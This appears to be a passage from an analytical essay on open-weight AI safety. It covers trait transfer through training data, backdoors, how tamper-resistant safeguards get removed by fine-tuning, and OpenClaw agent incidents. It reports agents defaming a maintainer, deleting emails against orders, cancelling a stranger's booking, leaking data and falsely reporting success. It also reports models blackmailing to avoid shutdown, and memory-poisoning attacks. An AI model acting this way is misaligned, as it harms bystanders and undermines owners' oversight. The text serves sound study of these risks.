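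A preference for cats is harmless, but *Subliminal Steering* (2026) notes that researchers have also transferred misalignment this way. A shared origin isn't always necessary. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary instructions and the researchers filter out anything that mentions its bias. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that such data carried biases between Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT models, even after screening by filters set to look for the specific bias. Later work found that simple text analysis could detect faint traces of the bias in the wording, so phantom transfer may be ordinary learning from clues that the filters missed.

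### Parents, teachers and Inkling

In its manifesto, Thinking Machines complains that laboratories use each flagship model to write training data for the next model and to score that model, so every generation is "raised on its parent's outputs and judged by its parent's tastes". This is plausible even without subliminal learning, since a model trained to imitate its predecessor's replies and to score well when its predecessor judges it will probably come to resemble it. Phantom transfer suggests that filtering the replies would not remove every shared trait.

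Subliminal learning in the strict sense may be a bigger problem for small owners than for the laboratories the manifesto criticises. It depends on the two models sharing an origin, which a laboratory avoids when it starts its next flagship from new random weights. Small owners often train a model on text written by another version of the same model. For example, the appliance shop might have a popular version of Qwen write 5,000 practice conversations, then train another copy of the same Qwen on them. If the popular version's maker had trained it to flatter people, the shop's assistant might pick up the habit even if the shop deleted every flattering reply. All the owners who used that version could acquire the same fault.

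Thinking Machines trained its own model, Inkling, partly on examples from outside models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Raschka, these examples came at the start of Inkling's later training, and most of the computing power for that stage then went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks. An owner who downloads Inkling may therefore inherit some of Moonshot's choices as well as those of Thinking Machines, because even a model built from scratch can take on values from the models that supplied its training examples.

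Inkling doesn't necessarily share Kimi's political slant. The two models have different origins, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the later reinforcement learning may have changed much of what Inkling first copied. An experiment by the company CTGT gives some further reassurance. The company trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on financial answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, then compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar control. DeepSeek censored its answers, but the newly trained GPT-OSS behaved like the original, CTGT's founder wrote in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. However, the experiment covered only one pair of models, and the financial training data gave GPT-OSS little opportunity to copy political answers. Training on broader subjects might have had a different effect, so only testing Inkling itself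 would show what it inherited.

An owner would learn little about this from the company's standard documents. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says that the training data came from public sources and third parties or was synthetic. Neither the card nor the general description in the company's *Training Data Documentation* names the models that wrote the synthetic part, though the company did disclose Kimi's role when it released Inkling. The card warns that Inkling may reflect biases in its training data and advises owners to run their own evaluations.

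### What an owner can check

An owner can ask a model as many questions as they like, examine its internal activity and retrain it, while a user of a closed model can only ask questions. For this reason, the *Nature* study couldn't repeat its training experiment on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and instead compared their answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Raters found GPT-4o's Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84 per cent of the time. An owner's copy also stays the same until the owner changes it, whereas a company can replace a hosted model the day after an audit. One good audit of a public model is therefore useful to everyone who holds the same file.

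The closed model's developer has an advantage over both because it holds the training data, on which Lamerton and Roger's check worked best. It may well be able to find something an outsider planted. But if the developer itself planted a loyalty, users would have to rely on the developer to report it.

Few owners can make full use of their access. Running the full version of Inkling takes at least two terabytes of graphics memory, or 16 of Nvidia's H200 processors, and the compressed version needs 600 gigabytes. Jiralerspong and Bricken worked with much smaller models, but their comparisons still used 100 million matched samples of internal activity. A small owner can realistically ask the model a few hundred questions in each language its customers use, and otherwise has to rely on audits by others.

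A former American diplomat, writing in Just Security, calls the US government's testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic" and says that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. In its 2026 audit of the open-weight GLM-5.2, CAISI found that the model would help develop computer attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models.

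Audits of released open-weight models have so far found slants and uneven safeguards. Researchers had planted all the backdoors and secret loyalties described above. American officials fear that Chinese models contain hidden backdoors, but Albergotti writes that nobody has produced solid evidence of one. This is only modestly reassuring, because the detection methods that work best on planted examples are new, and a competent attacker would choose behaviour that they tend to miss.

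## Whether safety can be made to survive modification

An owner who discovers a slant in a downloaded model wants to be able to train it out. The developer usually wants its safety training to last, but ordinary fine-tuning can damage that training and hostile fine-tuning can remove it. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safety property survives later changes to the weights, including deliberate attempts to remove it. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to increase it, but the best-known ones did much worse when other people tested them.

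### Measuring durability

Researchers usually measure a safeguard's durability by counting the training steps it withstands before the dangerous behaviour returns. According to the essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, ordinary refusal training fails within a few steps, while a well-known defence called TAR withstands hundreds. The counts depend heavily on who does the testing. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, although independent testers had confirmed only several hundred.

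Hossain and colleagues look instead for the worst outcome that a tester can produce. For a model with weights θ, they try a set A of modifications and record

D(θ) = max H(a(θ)), over every a in A for which U(a(θ)) ≥ 0.9 · U(θ).

H is the harmfulness of the modified model's answers, from 0 to 1, and U is its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A low D means a durable safeguard. The condition on U excludes modifications that wreck the model. Without this condition, one model looked very harmful even though its score on the general test had fallen from 59 to 18 per cent, so it would have been little help with anything difficult.

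The team tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, testing 40 settings for each pairing of model and tampering method. D was above 0.74 for every model, including five with added defences. Larger models were not protected in a smaller trial, where D reached 0.88 for a model with 32 billion weights and 0.93 for one with 70 billion.

A worst-case measure of a safeguard is more appropriate for determined attackers than for honest owners. If a safeguard survives 80 per cent of training runs, an owner who trains once will probably keep it. Someone who wants to remove it can train ten times and has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of succeeding at least once. The safeguard is therefore fairly good against accidents but nearly useless against attack, and calling it "durable" means little without saying which was tested.

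### Training weights to resist change

TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) is the best-known attempt to make a model's weights resist modification. The developer first trains the model to produce nonsense about a dangerous subject, then repeatedly simulates fine-tuning attacks meant to recover the knowledge and adjusts the weights so that they fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) called TAR the first method to withstand its developers' rigorous tests, and reported resistance for up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps against 28 variations of attack.

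A few months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of these tests on a version of Llama 3 8B that TAR was meant to keep free of knowledge about biological weapons. The model initially scored about 25 per cent on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge, no better than guessing. Originally, further training had recovered none of this knowledge in two of the three tests. Qi and colleagues ran each test five times, changing only the random seed, and the best run in each passed 60 per cent, close to the undefended model's score. Widely used training software made the recovery more reliable. An early version of the defended model scored above 45 per cent without any retraining, because the testers put the questions in the model's normal chat format.

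They found the same weakness in a second defence, RepNoise. Its original test had presented the training examples in a fixed order, so every repetition gave the same result. When they shuffled the examples, some runs left the model about as harmful as one with no defence. The original results for both methods were reproducible, but each showed only one of a wide range of possible outcomes, and an attacker can keep trying new runs.

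TAR also damaged the model in ways its developers' tests largely missed. The table shows percentage scores for the original model and two versions of the defended one.

| Test | Original | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

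The second version no longer revealed its knowledge in the chat format, but it often answered questions like "What is microbiology?" with gibberish. Both versions complied with other kinds of harmful requests more often than the original did, perhaps because the new training had weakened their earlier tendency to refuse.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, as makers of safes do. One common rating certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes. By that standard, TAR may have some value, since it makes some attempts at tampering harder.

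The 2026 results are not much better. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness of Llama 3 8B by 0.12, but the model's general score had fallen from about 45 to 18 per cent before any tampering. Some of that fall came from the model ignoring the required answer format. The team also rebuilt seven defences of this type and applied each to three models. On the two chat models, four of the defences left average harmfulness after deliberate tampering within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two others cut Llama's general score below 10 per cent, and tampering still raised its harmfulness to at least 0.70.

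Some of these methods helped against weaker threats. When the team limited the tampering to 64 steps on data that was only 2 per cent harmful, a defence called Booster held one Qwen model's harmfulness to 0.07, compared with 0.56 without it. However, the team had tuned Booster against this same test, and a Llama model with the defence still scored 0.41. Another defence reduced the average harm caused by ordinary, harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. The situation of an appliance shop with a few dishonest transcripts among its training examples is closer to these weak tests than to the strong ones, so a defence that fails against attackers might still be useful to the shop.

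A model that resists retraining can still be vulnerable to other kinds of tampering. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested three small models, two of which had safeguards from special safety training, and found that tampering that leaves the weights unchanged, and takes fewer resources than retraining, still produced many more harmful answers.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model can't reveal what it never learned, so O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training text and then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A quick search for suspicious terms flagged about 8 per cent of the documents, and the strictest version of the filter dropped them all. A gentler version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones, such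 as ordinary biology papers. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects and far worse on questions related to biological threats. When the filtered models had to judge each answer separately, they did no better than chance. Testing them this way mattered because always picking the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test scores 46 per cent, and a model can learn tricks like that without knowing any biology.

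The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either. Fine-tuning on the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. For an honest owner, the most useful result may be that filtering survives ordinary customisation.

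The 300 million tokens amount to about 0.05 per cent of the models' original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that somebody able to run a hundred training steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be the real obstacle. The dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. The essay on moving targets is more pessimistic about such barriers. It argues that if an attacker has a capable AI to help with the engineering, tamper resistance mostly amounts to raising the attacker's costs.

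Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given later. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood a test that combined further training with supplied documents. The team also trained models on deliberately false biology, so that they would be misinformed rather than just ignorant. This often made them better at answering the biology questions, possibly because it taught them the usual patterns in such questions.

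Partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related collections in the training text of gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training text had not been cut in this way, and found no substantial difference in biology. A model that reads a fact in ten documents can presumably still learn it from five. This is only rough evidence about filtering, however, because it compares two different models.

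### Constraints during fine-tuning and repairs afterwards

Other defences act when the owner trains. The owner can minimise

L_task(θ) + λ · L_safe(θ),

where L_task measures error on the owner's examples, L_safe measures departure from safe behaviour on a separate set, and λ sets how much weight safety gets. The penalty on changes to the first few words of an answer, which largely preserved one Llama model's refusals at a small cost to its summaries, is a defence of this kind.

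Hossain and colleagues left such methods out of their tests of open-weight models because nobody can force people who download a model to use them. A hosting company can build the penalty into its fine-tuning service, but the owner of a downloaded copy can remove it by setting λ to zero. The honest shop has no reason to do that, however. If popular fine-tuning software included a safety term by default, it would probably protect many owners who had never heard of the problem, though their customers could not be sure it was switched on.

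Han and Takahashi propose a repair for models that have already lost some of their safety. They compare the internal activity of the developer's original assistant on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction associated with harm. A small file then strengthens activity along that direction, by 20 per cent in the smaller models and 40 per cent in the larger ones. Finding the direction takes a minute or two on one graphics card, and the same file works on any model fine-tuned from the same original. The table shows the average change in points when they applied the file to the published models described earlier. As before, a fall in over-refusal means more refusals of harmless requests.

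| Original model | Harmful requests | Computer misuse | Over-refusal | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

On the smallest models, the repair more than reversed the 4.9-point drop that fine-tuning had caused on harmful requests, and it recovered about 55 per cent of the average loss across all four measures. On the largest, extra refusals and lost ability cancelled the gains. Three of the eight small Llama models ended up worse overall, which the averages do not show. Using only one of the three AI judges, rather than their majority vote, sometimes turned the average safety gain into a loss.

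An owner can detach the file as easily as attach it. Han and Takahashi don't claim that it resists people who adapt their attacks to it, and they warn that similar files could also help someone weaken a model. The repair is an easy option for an owner who wants a safer model and will test for side effects, but it doesn't protect the public from an owner who doesn't want one.

### Teaching values earlier, and the reasons for them

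The defences so far concentrate on refusals and dangerous knowledge. A developer might also hope to give a model values that survive modification because they are connected to many other things it has learned. In 2025 Anthropic showed that models from several companies would sometimes behave very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used such dilemmas as a test in *Teaching Claude Why* to study which kinds of training generalise. Training older Claude models directly on similar dilemmas improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training them to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the situations were quite different. Training on documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and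 on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

The improvement also lasted through some later training. According to a summary by the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), Anthropic gave several versions of a small Claude model further reinforcement learning, and the versions that started better aligned kept their lead on all three measures throughout. But this later training was also aimed at harmlessness, so it pushed the models in the direction they were already going. An attacker's training will push the other way, and an owner's training on sales transcripts may do so too.

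The timing of training can matter as well as its content. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added a stage between the original training and the usual alignment training, in which a model reads invented documents discussing the principles it is supposed to follow. Two models then given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which principles they had read about. The added stage could help owners if it makes a small set of examples generalise sensibly. It would also give the developer a quiet influence over what an owner's examples teach, because the same 500 conversations could produce different characters in models that had earlier read different documents.

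In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* found that some kinds of training generalise much better than others. Both can be true, but Lindsey's account suggests that the better methods have not solved the problem, even for a company that controls every stage of training. Training that generalises well also won't necessarily last. A model could apply a principle in every situation its developer thought of and still lose it after a day of fine-tuning. The experiments on teaching reasons are therefore promising evidence about how to align a model, but weak evidence about how to keep it aligned once somebody else controls it.

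### Testing as if the safeguards were gone

If developers can't rely on safeguards in a model's weights, they can test how dangerous the model would be without them. In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no sign in public documents that the leading developers of open-weight models were doing this thoroughly. OpenAI published such a test the following month, before releasing gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, though not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. They retrained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible at biology and cyberattacks.

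In biology, the retrained model improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be under its threshold for high risk, on all but one of the company's own tests. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above the open-weight DeepSeek R1. The extra training changed very little on cyberattack tasks. The original model had never refused those tasks, and most of its failures had general causes, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. No version solved any of the exercises on simulated networks without hints.

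OpenAI concluded that releasing the weights would add little to what existing open models could already do. The comparison was cautious in one respect, because the team did not give rival models the same treatment and so probably underestimated them. But the team could still have missed abilities that more data or better tools would bring out.

Thinking Machines applied the same approach to Inkling in 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that refusals are not "a durable safeguard" for a model whose weights are public. The company trained versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, and found that they gave no more help with weapons or computer attacks than existing open-weight models did. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release: FAR.AI for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for general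 misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. None found that it would meaningfully increase real-world risk, or that its safeguards were meaningfully weaker than those of comparable models. The account gives no scores for the altered versions, so outsiders can't judge how close the comparison was.

Such tests are necessary because the published scores cover only the unaltered model. On StrongREJECT, a standard test of refusing harmful requests, Thinking Machines lists Inkling at 98.6 per cent and Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 at 98.7, but anyone can retrain Inkling. In the model card, Thinking Machines recommends adding filters around the model, which responsible owners may do but attackers won't. It also advises against using Inkling in medicine or law without additional fine-tuning. That is sensible advice for accuracy, but the fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals.

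Both companies relied mainly on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what is already available. This is a reasonable test for a single release, but small increases can add up over many. If each new model is allowed to be two points more dangerous than existing models, ten releases can raise the danger by 20 points without any of them failing the test. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning and want developers to consider absolute risk too. The test also depends on what other developers release, because once the least careful developer has published a dangerous model, a careful one can truthfully say that its own adds no danger.

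Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in stages, from hosted use to hosted fine-tuning to published weights, moving to the next stage only when the evidence supports it. During hosted fine-tuning, the company can watch for misuse and still withdraw access. It has not yet said what evidence would justify each step.

### A lock that also keeps the owner out

A safeguard in a model's weights reacts to the training examples, whatever the motives of the person supplying them. If it stops a burglar from training the model to explain locks, it also stops a locksmiths' school from doing so. A defence could in principle react only to data that no honest owner would use, but much of what an attacker wants also has legitimate uses. A crude safeguard can also impair more than it was meant to block, as TAR's gibberish about microbiology shows.

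Tamper resistance can also protect any behaviour a developer trains into a model, including harmful ones. Perplexity could remove most of R1's censorship because it was not tamper-resistant. With a method that worked, DeepSeek could have made the censorship as durable as the refusals about weapons. A developer could protect a secret loyalty in the same way. Every advance in tamper resistance therefore gives more power to whoever trains the model first, and decentralised deployment is supposed to prevent that concentration of power.

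Hosted fine-tuning has a different weakness, which is that users depend on the company's discretion. A lock in the weights applies a fixed rule that nobody can appeal, whereas a company can consider who is asking and make exceptions, for good or bad reasons. It can accept the school and refuse the burglar, but it could also have refused Perplexity, or accepted it and changed the terms a year later.

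An advocate of open weights could reasonably answer that the dilemma is mostly theoretical, because no lock yet works well enough to hinder a determined owner. That is true of refusals, so owners do have the control they were promised. But then the developer's safety training protects third parties only from owners who choose to keep it.

### Durable limits with adjustable values

Filtering may avoid part of the dilemma, because it removes knowledge without changing values. It worked for O'Brien and colleagues with biology, but in earlier experiments, filtering out toxic text had sometimes made models easier to misuse. When they tested models from one of those experiments, the filtered versions were not consistently harder to retrain. They suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, which a developer can withhold. Propensities, such as rudeness or willingness to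 help with a crime, don't require precise knowledge, so a model can pick them up from almost any text.

If they are right, developers can durably limit a model's knowledge without limiting what owners most want to change. A novelist or an appliance shop could freely set the model's manner, politics and priorities, and would not need the virology that the developer left out. The developer would only have to persuade owners to accept its choice of which knowledge to leave out. This would matter most for harms that a single bad owner among thousands could do to everyone.

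So far the evidence covers one field and models with 6.9 billion weights, tested mostly on multiple-choice questions. Thinking Machines, which wants to pursue the idea, acknowledges that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge by general reasoning. Filtering looks harder to apply to computer attacks than to biology, because attacks draw on the same skills as ordinary programming. Since gpt-oss failed mainly because of general weaknesses, a model that overcame them would probably become a better attacker with no special training. Filtering must also happen before training, so it cannot change models that people have already downloaded.

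Some owners have good reasons to want the missing knowledge. A vaccine laboratory could supply its own papers in the prompt, but that would use the same gap that worried O'Brien and colleagues. Researchers at Anthropic are studying another method, described on the company's *Alignment Science Blog*, for confining dual-use knowledge to particular modules of a model that can be switched on or off. If the method separated the knowledge cleanly, a developer could perhaps publish the weights without those modules and provide the complete model to laboratories it had vetted. Most owners would then fully control a slightly less knowledgeable model, while the few who needed the complete one would still need the developer's permission.

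Limits of this kind would not prevent everyday harms. An AI sales assistant needs no rare knowledge to tell a customer that a working washing machine is beyond repair.

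## What has happened when individuals ran their own agents

Everyday harms are easier to observe than rare catastrophes, and many people have run AI agents on their own machines since early 2026. Most studies of these agents concern OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that users instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) calls it the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026. One of these studies, *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports that OpenClaw came out in November 2025 and had more than 370,000 stars, a kind of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub by August 2026.

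### How an OpenClaw agent is built

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw, which has no model of its own, as a gateway that connects a model of the owner's choice to messaging channels, tools, memory and a scheduler. When a message arrives, OpenClaw adds the owner's files to it and sends everything to the model. The model can reply or request a tool, such as a command line or an email account. OpenClaw then runs the tool and returns the result to the model for the next step. By default, the scheduler also runs the model every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, even if nobody has sent a message.

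The owner sets the agent's character in a text file named SOUL.md, which holds its "core truths, personality traits, and safety boundaries", according to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Other files hold working instructions, facts about the owner and long-term memories. All these files are in plain English, and the agent can edit any of them. Owners can also add "skills", which are tools packaged with instructions. *VeriGrey* (2026) notes that anyone with a GitHub account can upload a skill to the public collection, and that an agent can add skills to itself.

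An OpenClaw owner controls almost everything except, in many cases, the model. Some owners run an open-weight model at home, while others pay a company such as Anthropic for each use of a hosted one. OpenClaw is good evidence of what happens when individuals write an AI's values and give it tools, but not of what happens when they train those values into the weights.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

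Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), Shambaugh explains that AI agents had been sending the project so much poor code that the maintainers began to require every contribution to have a human behind it who understood the changes. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request. Willison (2026) reports that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

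The agent's owner came forward anonymously six days later. Shambaugh reproduces the owner's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The owner had asked the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published, and afterwards told the agent only to act more professionally.

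The agent's SOUL.md described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not back down if it was right. Its one firm rule was not to be an asshole or leak private information. The 1,100-word attack on a volunteer broke the first part of that rule but was consistent with most of the file's other instructions. Shambaugh points out that the file contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

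Some of these values may not have been the owner's. The standard SOUL.md invites the agent to update the file as it learns who it is, and the owner did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared. Because of this case, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a later experiment with thirteen OpenClaw agents, did not let them edit their own SOUL.md.

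We also don't know how much the agent did alone. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that it wrote the post without direction, 20 per cent that the owner directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human was posing as an AI. Shambaugh found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that an agent was running, but the owner could have sent it a message at any point. Shapira and colleagues tested OpenClaw in the same month and found that their agents rarely took the initiative without detailed instructions. That is some reason to doubt that MJ Rathbun acted alone, although its owner had told it to schedule reminders for nearly everything.

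The owner could have stopped the agent at once but left it running for six days. The companies supplying its models could have cut it off, but the owner had switched between several so that none of them saw everything it was doing. Shambaugh had no way to trace the owner and could only answer in public. He did so the same day and thinks it protected his reputation. He also thinks he was unusually well prepared, because he knew immediately that the writer was an AI, and he expects the next thousand targets to be less prepared.

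### The deleted emails

Summer Yue directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. In February she asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026). Krebs (2026) writes that Yue's screenshots show her repeatedly ordering it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. As far as her posts show, she was the only person harmed.

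Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* says that the instruction to ask before acting disappeared during the run. OpenClaw summarises a conversation when it becomes too long for the model, and the summary can omit an instruction. That would explain why the agent failed on her much larger main inbox.

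A few good weeks would be weak evidence even if nothing had changed. An agent on the default schedule wakes 48 times a day. If one wake-up in 10,000 leads to a harmful mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 10 per cent over three weeks (1 − 0.9999^1,008) and about 83 per cent over a year.

### The gym waiting list

In August Australia's ABC reported on a man named Andrew, who works for an AI company and had asked his agent to book gym classes (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI Genie in the Wild*). The agent found a way to book several weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It cancelled the reservation of the person in first place and told him he was now third. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that Andrew was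 alarmed and asked the agent to put the person back, but it couldn't.

Unlike Yue's agent, this one advanced its owner's goal, but it harmed a stranger who had no dealings with it. Andrew had asked whether something was possible, and the agent found out by doing it. He learned of the cancellation only afterwards, so he had no chance to stop it. The Australian government's cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), treated the case as an example of goal misalignment, in which an agent achieves what the user requested in a way the user did not approve.

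Incident reports do not show how often agents cause serious problems. If 100,000 people run agents and journalists report ten serious cases, the true rate is one in 10,000 if they hear of every case, but one in 100 if they hear of only one case in a hundred. Nobody has a good count of the agents either, since people can star a project on GitHub without using it. Reporters are also more likely to cover some incidents than others, such as an alignment researcher losing control of her own AI.

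### What owners report

Ma and colleagues looked more broadly, collecting about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw from 31 January to 26 April 2026. They kept the 73,093 in which people described using it themselves. An AI recorded what mattered to the writer of each post and whether the writer had got it, and in 54.6 per cent of posts the writer had. The table shows the main kinds of outcome in the 44,767 posts that described one.

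| Outcome the post described | Posts | Writer got what mattered to them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1 |
| How well the agent did the task | 18,646 | 67.7 |
| Money and computing used | 6,955 | 34.7 |
| Work of supervising the agent | 1,914 | 29.4 |
| Risk to data or systems | 1,026 | 10.7 |

Owners were mostly content with what their agents delivered but unhappy with what it took to run them. Only 2.3 per cent of these posts were about risk, and the ones the researchers read closely usually described access the owner had granted, without any damage so far. The last row therefore does not measure how often agents caused harm.

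The posts also show how owners try to keep control. One put the agent on a rented server so that it couldn't reach personal files. Another let it prepare messages freely but required that "nothing sends without a human". Others gave their agents more access over time, including one who was arranging a phone number and a debit card for the agent. Ma and colleagues found that setting limits in advance and reading logs afterwards took owners little effort, but requests for approval during a task annoyed them. One owner's agent kept asking permission for things the owner had just told it to do. Another owner's agent ran on a machine without a screen, where the approval windows never appeared. An owner who tires of such requests may give an agent the kind of blanket permission that MJ Rathbun had.

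The study doesn't count how many owners use each kind of control, and one person may have written many of the posts. A more serious limitation is that owners wrote all the posts. Andrew might have posted that his agent had moved him up the list, but the person it removed would not appear in the data. High satisfaction among owners is therefore evidence of alignment with owners, not with anyone else their agents affect.

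The software has also changed since the spring. *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that version 2.0, released in September, changed installation, memory, skills and security. Reliability was still a problem in November, when the OpenClaw Foundation published ShellBench, a test of 100 everyday tasks using realistically untidy emails, calendars and spreadsheets. Even agents using the leading models failed, on average, to fully complete four in ten tasks, according to Rubio-Licht's *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (2026). Most such failures presumably leave the owner with unfinished work and hurt nobody.

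### What outsiders could make agents do

Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents, four using the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and two using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the agents email accounts and unrestricted command-line access, and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches.

Many of the agents' failures took no technical skill to cause. One researcher, a stranger to the agent's owner, claimed to be in a hurry, and the agent gave him a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to give out a social security number when asked for it directly, but when asked for the email containing it, sent the whole email, which also included a bank account number. A second researcher asked an agent to keep a secret and then to delete the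 message that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting a message, so it wiped its own email setup and reported success. The owner could no longer use the agent's email, and the secret was still on the mail provider's server.

The agents resisted some attempts, including a request to help forge an email. Shapira and colleagues say they were looking for weaknesses, not estimating failure rates. A cautious owner would also have granted less access. *Your Agent, Their Asset* tested a live OpenClaw agent more systematically, with four leading models and 12 kinds of attack. Planting false material in the agent's memory, character files or skills made attacks succeed at high rates with every model, and the researchers concluded that the weakness lay in the agent's design rather than in any one model.

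### Sorting the failures by cause

Most of these failures have more than one cause. The table gives a judgement of which cause mattered most and whether the outcome would have been different if a company had run the whole agent as a hosted service.

| Case | Main cause | Other causes | Would a hosted agent have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Shambaugh | Owner's instructions and neglect | Model; software that let the agent publish and edit its character | Probably |
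| Yue's emails | Surrounding software | Possibly the model | Only with better software |
| Gym waiting list | Model | Booking software | Doubtful |
| Emails given to strangers | Outsider's manipulation | Model; weak identity checks | Partly |

The surrounding software seems to have been at fault in a simpler case too. In January the engineer Chris Boyd gave his agent access to his text messages. It sent more than 500 texts to him and his wife, and texted random contacts too. Boyd blamed a "half-baked", haphazardly assembled program, according to Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). A company would probably have caught that fault in testing, or at least limited how many messages an agent could send in an hour.

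A central provider would have made the most difference in Shambaugh's case. It would have seen the agent's instructions and posts together, known who the customer was and been able to shut the agent down that evening. It would also have been unlikely to offer a default character that calls itself a god. MJ Rathbun's owner had deliberately set the agent up so that no company had that combination of information and control.

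Yue's emails needed a different remedy. Her condition was only a sentence in the model's prompt, so it stopped working when the model lost or ignored it. A delete function that required the owner to press a button first would have worked whatever the model did, and so would a stop button on her phone. A large company might build these safeguards sooner because a mistake would affect all its customers, but OpenClaw's developers can build them too, so private ownership did not cause this failure.
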